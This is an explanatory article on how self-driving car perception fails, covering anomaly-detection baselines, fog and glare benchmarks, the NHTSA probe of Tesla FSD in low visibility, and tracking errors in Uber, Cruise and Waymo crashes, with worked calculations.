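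*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) repeats the STU team's results for two standard ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks and flags a point as suspicious if they disagree about it. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, with different parts randomly switched off each time.

| Result on STU's validation recordings | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
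|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unfamiliar point scores as more suspicious than an ordinary one | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| Share of ordinary points flagged when the method catches 95% of unfamiliar ones | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| Average precision for points | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Share of unfamiliar objects found | 17.7% | 3.5% |

Despite its 90.9%, the deep ensemble is of little use on its own because unfamiliar points are so rare. In a scan with 100,000 points, 50 of them on a bucket, the ensemble would have to flag about 37,000 ordinary points to catch 95% of the bucket. It also does poorly on whole objects. It found 17.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and its combined score for precision and detection rate was 9.1%, which implies that only about 6% of the objects it reported were really unfamiliar. A car that slowed down for every report would slow down needlessly about fifteen times for each real anomaly it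 found.

These are baselines that the STU team adapted from existing methods to show how hard the task is, and researchers have been trying to beat them. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses STU along with SemanticKITTI, an older lidar dataset in which the researchers treat classes such as "other-object" as unfamiliar. With the older dataset, they don't have to collect debris, but objects from a leftover class in ordinary street recordings are probably a weaker test than a surfboard on the road.

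### Fog, glare and failed sensors

An ordinary car can become as hard to detect as an overturned truck if the sensors record it poorly. In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues measured this effect by altering recordings from two widely used driving datasets to create KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. They simulated 27 conditions that degrade sensor data, including fog, snow, strong sunlight, blur, missing lidar points and misaligned sensors, and tested 24 detectors. Each altered scene has an unaltered original, so any drop in a detector's score between the two must come from the alteration rather than from a more difficult scene.

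Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. Distortions caused by motion did the most harm across all the detectors. The results support using more than one kind of sensor, but they can't show how often a car would crash. Simulated fog is added to a clear recording by calculation, and it may leave out droplets on the lens or the way other drivers slow down. Adding a sensor can also create a new weakness, since a network always trained with lidar data may perform poorly when the lidar fails.

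Darkness and unfamiliar places cause related problems through domain shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those on the road. In fog or glare, though, some of the information may never reach the software, and training can't restore it. A human driver can't see through dense fog either, but a careful one notices the fog and slows down.

### Tesla's low-visibility crashes

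A long federal investigation is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), including its earlier beta versions, detects poor visibility. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

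In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. This is another form of self-monitoring, but it checks the quality of the view instead of looking for strange objects.

By March 2026 the investigation had grown to nine crashes, still with one death. That month the regulator upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a safety recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million. The investigation began in 2024 by examining whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility, but the alleged defect is now more specific: the system fails to detect its own degraded state and to warn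 the driver appropriately.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. So the detector or the tracker failed, and the software that should have caught that failure also failed.

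The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. The update presumably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

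The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with the system engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. But the count doesn't give a crash rate, and a fleet of 3.2 million vehicles will have some crashes in fog whoever is driving. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. A fair comparison would also need the mileage in fog, glare and dust.

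### Tesla's position and the state of the case

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term presumably refers to using the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas may have lost detail. That could help with low sun, provided that the glare hasn't overwhelmed the sensor. It seems less likely to help with fog or dust, which block and scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for its assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

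NHTSA quotes a post from Tesla claiming that the supervised system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and one from its chief executive, Elon Musk, claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". But Tesla says in small print on its website that drivers must actively supervise and that the feature doesn't make the car autonomous. The regulator has asked the company whether each of fifteen such statements is accurate. Their accuracy is relevant to the crashes because the drivers may not have known that they needed to intervene or that the cameras were performing poorly.

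The July letter also mentions an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers especially relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar improved safety, but the title may be misleading, and the text isn't public. According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The regulator wants to know why, and what testing Tesla did to check whether drivers would still notice the alert.

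Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply to the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the radar document, the crash data, the alerts and the reduction of false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as continuing, and its timeline of Tesla cases listed no safety recall resulting from it.

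Outsiders may not learn much from the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks similar protection for material about eight incidents. Companies often have legitimate reasons to protect technical data, but these requests mean the best evidence on how well the monitor works is likely to stay private.

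### How early a warning has to come

A monitor can correctly detect poor visibility but alert the driver too late. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres every second. If a driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and press the brake, an alert one second before impact does not help. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks how long Tesla's system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off.

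A monitor that warns earlier relies on weaker evidence, so it gives more false warnings. Drivers who have often seen the same warning in clear weather will probably ignore it when it is correct. Setting the monitor's threshold therefore involves the same trade-off as setting the detector's. The regulator has asked Tesla how many correct and false warnings its "Vision Failsafe" software gave, how many cases it missed, and how many scenes with fog, dust or glare were in the data used to train and test it.

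The car could also respond without waiting for the driver. If software can estimate how far the cameras can see, the planner can choose a speed at which the car could stop within that distance. With 50 metres of visibility, half a second of delay and the braking rate used for the overturned truck, the limit is about 78 km/h. Careful drivers also slow down in fog, and a false warning would then delay the trip slightly without alarming anyone. But the estimate has to be right, and it may be difficult to tell from camera images whether a road is empty or fog is hiding the next car.

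### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The investigation has revived an old dispute about sensors. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that glare, fog and dust leave Tesla's system "essentially blind" because it relies only on cameras. That is probably too strong in general, since thin fog only shortens a camera's range, but low sun can certainly hide a vehicle.

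A second sensor can reduce the share of objects that a car misses. Suppose a camera misses a share *p* of objects and a lidar misses a share *q*. The chance that both miss an object is *p* times the chance that the lidar misses an object the camera has missed. If the two sensors fail independently, that second chance is *q*, so both miss a share *pq* of objects. A camera that misses 1% of objects and a lidar that misses 2% would then both miss 0.02%, or one object in 5,000.

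Real sensors share some causes of failure. Suppose a camera misses 1% of objects and a lidar misses 2%, except for the 1% of objects in dense fog, where each sensor misses half. Over all conditions, the camera misses 1.49% and the lidar 2.48%. Multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.037%, or one object in about 2,700. But the true rate is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.27%, or one in 370. This is about seven times higher, and 93% of the joint misses happen in the 1% of cases with fog.

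A camera is therefore best paired with a sensor that fails for different reasons. Radar fits best because fog, dust and low sun affect it little, though it gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape. Lidar doesn't need daylight, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses too. Different hardware also helps little if the software has the same gaps. For example, if engineers train the camera and lidar detectors on the same class list, both may fail to recognize the overturned truck. Dirt on the car or an error in the shared clock can also affect several sensors at once.

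Musk objects that when sensors disagree, the software has to decide which one to rely on and may choose wrongly. He has a point. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, the joint miss rate falls to *pq*, but the false alarms roughly add up. With one false alarm per 1,000 km from each sensor, the car would brake for nothing about twice in that distance. If it brakes only when both sensors report an object, most false alarms disappear, but the car misses anything that either sensor misses. In the first example, that is nearly 3% of objects, which is more than the camera alone would miss.

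Good fusion software avoids both of these crude rules by weighting each sensor according to the conditions. It can also make use of disagreement between sensors. If radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera doesn't, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down while it collects more evidence. A car with only cameras has fewer ways to detect that they have failed, as seems to have happened in the Tesla crashes. Several overlapping cameras help if one lens is dirty, but much less if the whole car is in a cloud of dust.

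The strongest argument for using only cameras is that they make cars cheaper, which can help a company reach more customers and collect more recordings of rare events. People also drive with two eyes, although they understand what they see far better than these systems do. Waymo's lower crash rates don't prove that its additional sensors make driving safer, because its robotaxis drive on streets that the company has mapped, while Tesla's customers drive almost anywhere. More sensors also wouldn't necessarily fix the cases in which a Waymo detected something but misjudged it.

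For fog, glare and dust specifically, though, the evidence favours adding a second kind of sensor. Both the corruption tests and the physics of radar point that way. A comparison of Tesla's cars before and after it removed radar would be better evidence than either, and the regulator has asked the company for its poor-visibility test results from both periods.

A supervised Tesla relies on the driver as a backup to its cameras, but fog and glare can impair both the cameras and the driver's eyes. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual also warns that the cabin camera won't monitor a driver whose sunglasses hide their eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the road cameras while giving the driver a reason to wear sunglasses that prevent this monitoring.

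## Losing track of objects over time

Fog or glare can make a system lose track of a vehicle, as may have happened in some of the Tesla crashes. A system can also lose track of an object in clear view, with every sensor working. If the tracker stops linking new detections of an object to earlier ones, the system may still report something in the right place but can't determine where the object is going.

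### How a tracker works

Trackers rely on temporal consistency, the expectation that real objects don't vanish, jump or change kind from one moment to the next, which engineers can also use to search recordings for mistakes. A typical tracker repeats four steps, often ten or more times a second:

1. Predict where each known object should be by now.
2. Match the new detections to those predictions.
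3. Correct the position and velocity of each matched object.
4. Start a new track for any detection without a match, and delete any track that has gone unmatched for too long.

The simplest prediction assumes that an object keeps its velocity. Let *x* be its position in one direction, *v* its velocity and Δt the time between scans. If the next detection puts the object at *z*, then:

- Predicted position = *x* + *v*Δt, with *v* unchanged
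- Error *r* = *z* − predicted position
- New position = predicted position + α*r*
- New velocity = *v* + (β/Δt)*r*

The weights α and β, usually between 0 and 1, determine how strongly the tracker responds to the new measurement. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which recalculates such weights at every step from the estimated uncertainty.

Suppose a pedestrian is 5.00 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, so *v* is −1.4. The scans are 0.1 seconds apart, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The predicted position is 4.86 metres, but the detector measures 4.80 metres, so the error is −0.06. The tracker updates its position estimate to 4.83 metres and its velocity estimate to −1.46 metres a second. It moves the position estimate only halfway to the measured position because a single measurement may be several centimetres out.

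Prediction also makes the matching easier. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves two metres between scans, so in dense traffic the detection nearest to its old position could belong to the vehicle behind it. Trackers therefore search near the predicted position and reject detections too far from it. They can still swap the identities of two people who pass close to each other.

If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the tracker has no detection to match and can only keep predicting her position. After one second, it puts her 3.37 metres from the car's path. If its estimate of her velocity is off by 0.3 metres a second, the predicted position will be off by 0.3 metres at that point and by 0.9 metres after three seconds. She may also have stopped behind the van. Engineers therefore limit how long the tracker keeps a track without a new detection. If the limit is too short, the system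 loses people who walk behind vans, but if it is too long, the car may brake for people who have already left.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data Uber supplied. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

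The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was doing about 45 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures on the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Estimated distance from the centre of the car's lane |
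|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None | 9.2 m |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary | 8.5 m |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 6.9 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 6.4 m |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left | 6.2 to 4.4 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.3 m |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | 4.1 m |
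| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | 2.5 m |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | 2.0 m |

The distances are estimates. The NTSB places the woman roughly in the middle of two left-turn lanes when the radar first detected her. Based on the lane widths it gives, she was about 9.2 metres from the centre of the car's lane. She must have averaged about 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk, to cover that in 5.6 seconds. The distances in the table are based on her keeping to that pace.

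The system detected her early and tracked her until the impact. But each time her classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and relied instead on a typical goal for the new class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to follow the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

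The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the design didn't account for jaywalkers and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The system could use a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The constant-velocity equation shows how much the earlier positions mattered. By 4.2 seconds before impact, her distance from the centre of the car's lane had fallen from 9.2 to 6.9 metres in 1.4 seconds, a velocity of about −1.64 metres a second. Continuing that motion for 4.2 seconds gives 6.9 − 1.64 × 4.2 ≈ 0, which puts her in the centre of the lane when the car arrives. Without the history, her velocity is unknown. If the software sets it to zero, the equation gives 6.9 metres, well outside the lane. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the calculation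 with history still gives zero, and the one without it gives 4.3 metres. After each reset she therefore appeared to be stationary beside the car's path, though closer to it each time.

The table shows two times when a classification had lasted long enough to give the system a little history to use. At 3.9 seconds it had 0.3 seconds of history, during which she had walked half a metre, and at 2.5 seconds it had only 0.1 seconds. Both times, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Either her sideways movement was too small to measure reliably, or the assigned goal outweighed it. If the goal outweighed it, keeping the history would not have been enough on its own.

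At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. This plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within both limits, the car could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if a correct prediction had led it to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The radar had detected her 3.4 seconds before braking would have had to start.

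### Delayed braking and an inattentive operator

When the system recognised the emergency, at 1.2 seconds, it could not brake immediately because Uber had added a one-second delay, which it called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began.

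If the car could still have avoided a collision after the delay, the system would have braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard just to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

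The delay made the crash worse, but how much worse depends on Uber's other limits on braking. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Immediate braking within the limits then in force would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised its limit on how quickly braking could increase, setting it at 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

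Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off, as they always were when Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's features without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact, so by that assessment the system's failure was an obvious mistake.

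The agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. NTSB attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture.
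- The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.
- Insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

The discarded history isn't part of the probable cause, although a separate finding criticises how Uber managed the risk from the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Leaving the history out makes sense for a test vehicle, since Uber expected its software to make mistakes and employed an operator to catch them, but a driverless car with the same fault would have had no operator to blame.

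Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, but these gave little warning because another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them.

### The back half of a bus

Five years later, a Cruise robotaxi had the opposite problem. It relied on old information about something it could no longer detect and gave too little weight to what was directly in front of it.

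On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus, which has two sections linked by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco ahead of a Cruise robotaxi. The car detected both sections, according to The Brake Report's account of the filing, but the rear section then completely hid the front. Cruise said its software could wrongly calculate that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even if the bus was slowing down. The Robot Report says the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt, and Autoblog (2023) reported moderate damage to the front of the car.

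Suppose the bus was moving at 5 metres a second when its front section disappeared from view, and then braked at 2 metres per second squared. It would travel 6 metres in the next two seconds, but software that assumed a constant velocity would predict that the hidden section had travelled 10 metres. If the software also assumed that the rear section kept up with the front, it would expect 4 metres more space than there was.

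A human driver would have watched the back of the bus. The software made its error because of the joint between the bus's sections, but it could have used that joint to avoid the error. Because the sections are connected, a slowing rear section is strong evidence that the front is slowing down too.

Cruise updated all the affected cars within two days. NHTSA (2023) counted 300 of them and said the flaw involved articulated vehicles in general, including tractor-trailers. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* mentions no other collision from the same cause.

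### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

Two Waymos hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane in the middle of the road, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later another Waymo did the same. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody. The report does not mention anything blocking either car's view of the pickup.

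The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of straightening out behind the tow truck. Waymo says its software may have predicted the wrong motion for a vehicle in this position, but doesn't say what motion it predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck, as an ordinary trailer would, or that it would move in the direction its body was pointing.

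Either prediction could have made the lane seem about to clear. If the trucks were travelling at 10 metres a second with the pickup's body at 15 degrees to the road, a model that assumed the pickup was moving along the line of its body would predict sideways movement of 10 × sin 15° ≈ 2.6 metres a second. The pickup's measured positions would have shown no such movement.

A simple constant-velocity model would probably have worked better here. Models that include how vehicles steer are usually more accurate, because a car's angle shows that it is about to turn before its position does. But the software also needs to check whether an object is moving as the model predicts, and rely on the model less if it isn't.

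Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. It described the configuration as exceptionally rare, which is plausible.

### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped on an officer's signal at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' summary of safety recall 26E087, and The Straits Times confirms that something temporarily hid the officer.

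The car needed to retain the police officer's instruction, which remained in force while the officer was out of sight. This differs from the Tempe fault with the pedestrian, because a tracker could have kept the officer's position perfectly and the car could still have moved off, since position doesn't determine whether a car may go. Neither article makes clear whether the software discarded the instruction or kept it but gave it too little weight.

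The collision also involved a vehicle that the car may never have detected before it emerged from behind the obstruction. If so, remembering earlier detections would not have helped. The software would have had to treat the space behind the obstruction as unknown instead of empty, and that uncertainty is a good reason to obey an officer who can see around it.

Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet.

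In all four collisions, the car had detected the pedestrian, vehicle or officer before its software made a mistake in using earlier information or predicting what would happen next. More memory would not have fixed all of these mistakes.

| Collision | Fault | Would keeping more history have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed | Probably, if the prediction gave them enough weight |
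| Cruise, March 2023 | Relied on the earlier motion of a hidden part of a bus | No, it already relied too heavily on old information |
| Waymo, December 2023 | Applied the wrong model of motion to a towed pickup | Only if the software used it to check the model |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Moved off when it could no longer detect the officer who had stopped it | Only if it included the officer's instruction |

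### Keeping track of hidden objects

A better tracker distinguishes between an object that it can't detect because something is in the way and one that has gone. Suppose *p* is the probability that a pedestrian is still at her predicted position and *d* is the chance of detecting her there in one scan. If the detector finds nothing, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

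*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

Here *p* is the probability that a tracked pedestrian is really there, and *d* is the probability that the system would detect her if she were. If *p* is 0.95 and nothing blocks the view, *d* might be 0.9. One missed detection then reduces *p* to 0.66, a second to 0.16, and a third to 0.02, so the tracker can delete her track within a third of a second. If a van hides her predicted position, *d* is zero and missed detections leave *p* at 0.95. A tracker that deletes objects after a fixed number of missed detections would treat both cases the same.

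The calculation assumes that missed detections are independent, which is often false. A detector that misses an overturned truck in one image will probably miss it in the next, so the tracker could assign a near-zero probability to a truck that is still there. A system can reduce this risk by requiring positive evidence that the space is empty, such as lidar echoes from the road behind the object's predicted position.

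A pedestrian also becomes harder to locate the longer she stays hidden. If she can move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction, after three seconds she could be anywhere within 6 metres of where she was last seen. The software can rule out any part of that area where it has a clear view and detects nobody. If she could step in front of the car from some part of the remaining area, the planner can slow the car without guessing exactly where she is.

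Engineers can also train a neural network to carry information forwards in time, as Waymo has done with its perception network. Such a network can learn patterns that nobody wrote into the tracker, such as how people walk when they come out from behind a bus. Storing every scan takes a lot of memory, though, since ten seconds of history at ten scans a second is a hundred scans. A compact record for each object takes less memory but loses some information. Training also requires recordings in which objects disappear and return, and are labelled even while hidden.

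A self-driving car needs to record each instruction separately, with a rule for when it ends. If an officer has stopped the car, the record could last until an officer waves it on or there is good evidence that the officers have left. Without such a rule, the car might block the junction indefinitely. Remote assistance suits this problem because the car can detect that it is waiting for a signal and request help. Neither article on Waymo's 2026 update makes clear whether the company chose a solution like this, or gives test results for it.

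After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to use all of an object's previous positions even when the classification changes. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber said the new version detected the woman and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted she would cross the car's path and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The original software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before it.

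The result is encouraging but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history. The new version had other changes, and it classified the woman correctly, so it may not have needed to carry her history from one class to another. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. A fairer test would change only the tracker and run it on many recordings, including some in which the car should not brake.

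Uber also told the agency that the changes, which included removing the one-second delay, had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

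## What diverse driving datasets reveal

A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh could show Uber whether its new software braked too often on those streets, but not how it would perform in another city, in snow or at night. Recordings from many places and conditions let testers compare a system's performance across them without sending a car out. Testers group the recordings by place or condition, run the same detector on each group and compare the scores.

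### The making of BDD100K

Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded BDD100K's 100,000 clips through Nexar, a dashcam company. Yu and colleagues drew the clips from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. Each clip lasts about 40 seconds, for a total of about 1,100 hours. The drivers had a single camera and a phone that logged rough position and movement, so the dataset has no lidar or radar data.

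The clips have tags for weather (six kinds), scene (six kinds, such as city street or highway) and time of day (three kinds). About as many were filmed at night as during the day.

Drawing boxes around objects takes much longer than adding a tag. Each clip has 1,200 frames, at 30 frames a second, and for image tasks the annotators labelled only the frame at the tenth second. Tracking needs a series of frames, so they also labelled 2,000 clips at five frames a second, or about 400,000 frames. In *Video Task Decathlon*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reused the dataset and found that, after removing duplicates, the tracking clips supplied 78% of the labelled training and validation images but made up about 2% of all clips.

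The number of labelled images overstates a dataset's variety, because two frames a fifth of a second apart show nearly the same thing. An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that more variety improves detection. A network trained on 278,000 frames from 1,400 tracking clips had an average precision (AP) of 28.1. Adding 70,000 single frames from 70,000 different clips raised it to 30.7, with only a quarter more images. The researchers didn't try adding 70,000 more frames from the same 1,400 clips, so some of the gain may come from having more data of any kind. Although detection improved, the tracker swapped objects' identities slightly more often.

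### Training by day and testing by night

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of conditions by training the same type of detector on different sets of 30,000 images. One set contained only daytime images, another only non-daytime images (night, and presumably dawn and dusk), and a third a random mix.

| Training images | AP on daytime images | AP on non-daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
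| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The scores look low partly because they include strict overlap requirements. With a requirement of only 0.5, the 30.6 becomes 56.0.

The daytime detector loses 7.0 points on non-daytime images. The detector trained on non-daytime images scores only 1.7 points higher on them, and it even does slightly better on daytime images than on non-daytime ones. Most of the 7.0-point loss therefore seems to come from non-daytime images being harder, rather than from their absence in training. Dark images contain less information, and annotators may also make more errors in them, which would lower the score of even a perfect detector.

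The daytime detector's AP drops most for small objects. It falls by 36%, from 16.4 to 10.5, for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 19% for large ones. Objects that look small in an image are mostly far away, so darkness probably shortens the range at which the detector is reliable, leaving less room to brake at highway speeds.

These results can't isolate the effect of darkness, because BDD100K's night clips show different streets and traffic from its day clips. The tests with simulated fog avoided this problem because each altered recording had a clear original.

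The random-mix detector is the best of the three on non-daytime images and only 1.1 points behind the daytime detector on daytime ones, so it's the obvious choice for a car that has to drive at all hours.

### Why city images make better training data

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with city streets and everything else, and got a stranger result.

| Training images | AP on city images | AP on non-city images |
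|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| Random mix | 28.7 | 26.6 |

On non-city images, the detector trained in cities scores 2.2 points higher than the one trained outside them, so matching the training images to the test conditions can't be all that matters. Averaging the scores in different ways separates three effects. One is the benefit of matching, which is the average of the two matched scores minus the average of the two mismatched ones. For the city experiment, that is (29.5 + 24.3) ÷ 2 − (26.5 + 24.9) ÷ 2 = 1.2.

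| Effect, in AP points | Daytime and non-daytime | City and non-city |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on the same kind of image | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Testing on daytime or city images, which are easier | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Training on daytime or city images, which teach more | 1.5 | 3.4 |

In the city experiment, the choice of training images had nearly three times the effect of matching, probably because city images contain more objects, so 30,000 of them provide more examples to learn from. The paper doesn't compare city and non-city images directly, but it reports 1.2 pedestrians per image in BDD100K and 7.0 in an older dataset recorded only in cities. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to BDD100K's inclusion of scenes such as highways.

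AP's equal weighting of the ten classes may also contribute, since bicycles count as much as cars. A detector trained mostly on highways will have had few bicycles in its training data, and detecting them poorly lowers its average even if it detects cars very well.

The scores by object size are consistent with both explanations. On non-city images, the two detectors almost tie on small objects, at 13.5 and 13.3, but the city-trained detector leads on large ones by 47.0 to 42.0. The non-city detector would do worse on large objects if it had learned from too few buses and cyclists. If the problem were distant traffic on open roads, it should have had an advantage on small objects. A better test would be to train both detectors on equal numbers of labelled objects in each class, instead of equal numbers of images.

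The 2.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 0.1-point gap between the city-trained detector and the random mix easily could be. For a robotaxi company adding freeways to a city service, these results are a reason to keep city recordings in the training data instead of training a separate freeway detector from scratch.

### From Germany to the United States

Countries differ in their signs, vehicles and buildings, so a detector may do worse abroad. Yu and colleagues compared BDD100K with Cityscapes, an older dataset from German cities, using a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They report that the network did much worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, but they illustrate this with pictures instead of scores.

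In the pictures, the network trained in Germany labelled sky as building and misread American highway signs. It also made errors at the bottom of the image, possibly because it had learned to expect the bonnet of the German recording car there. If so, those errors came from the camera setup rather than the country, and a different camera position in the same street might have caused them too.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, measured how much accuracy lidar detectors lose on unfamiliar datasets. They converted five datasets to a common format, trained a detector on each and tested it on all five. The five included KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, and Waymo's dataset, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 11.9 on unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's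 recordings, compared with 85.3 for the one trained on Waymo's own data.

Despite the large drop, the detector found most of the cars but drew inaccurate boxes around them. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a car, so the detector must estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Germany's best-selling car at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while America's was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long.

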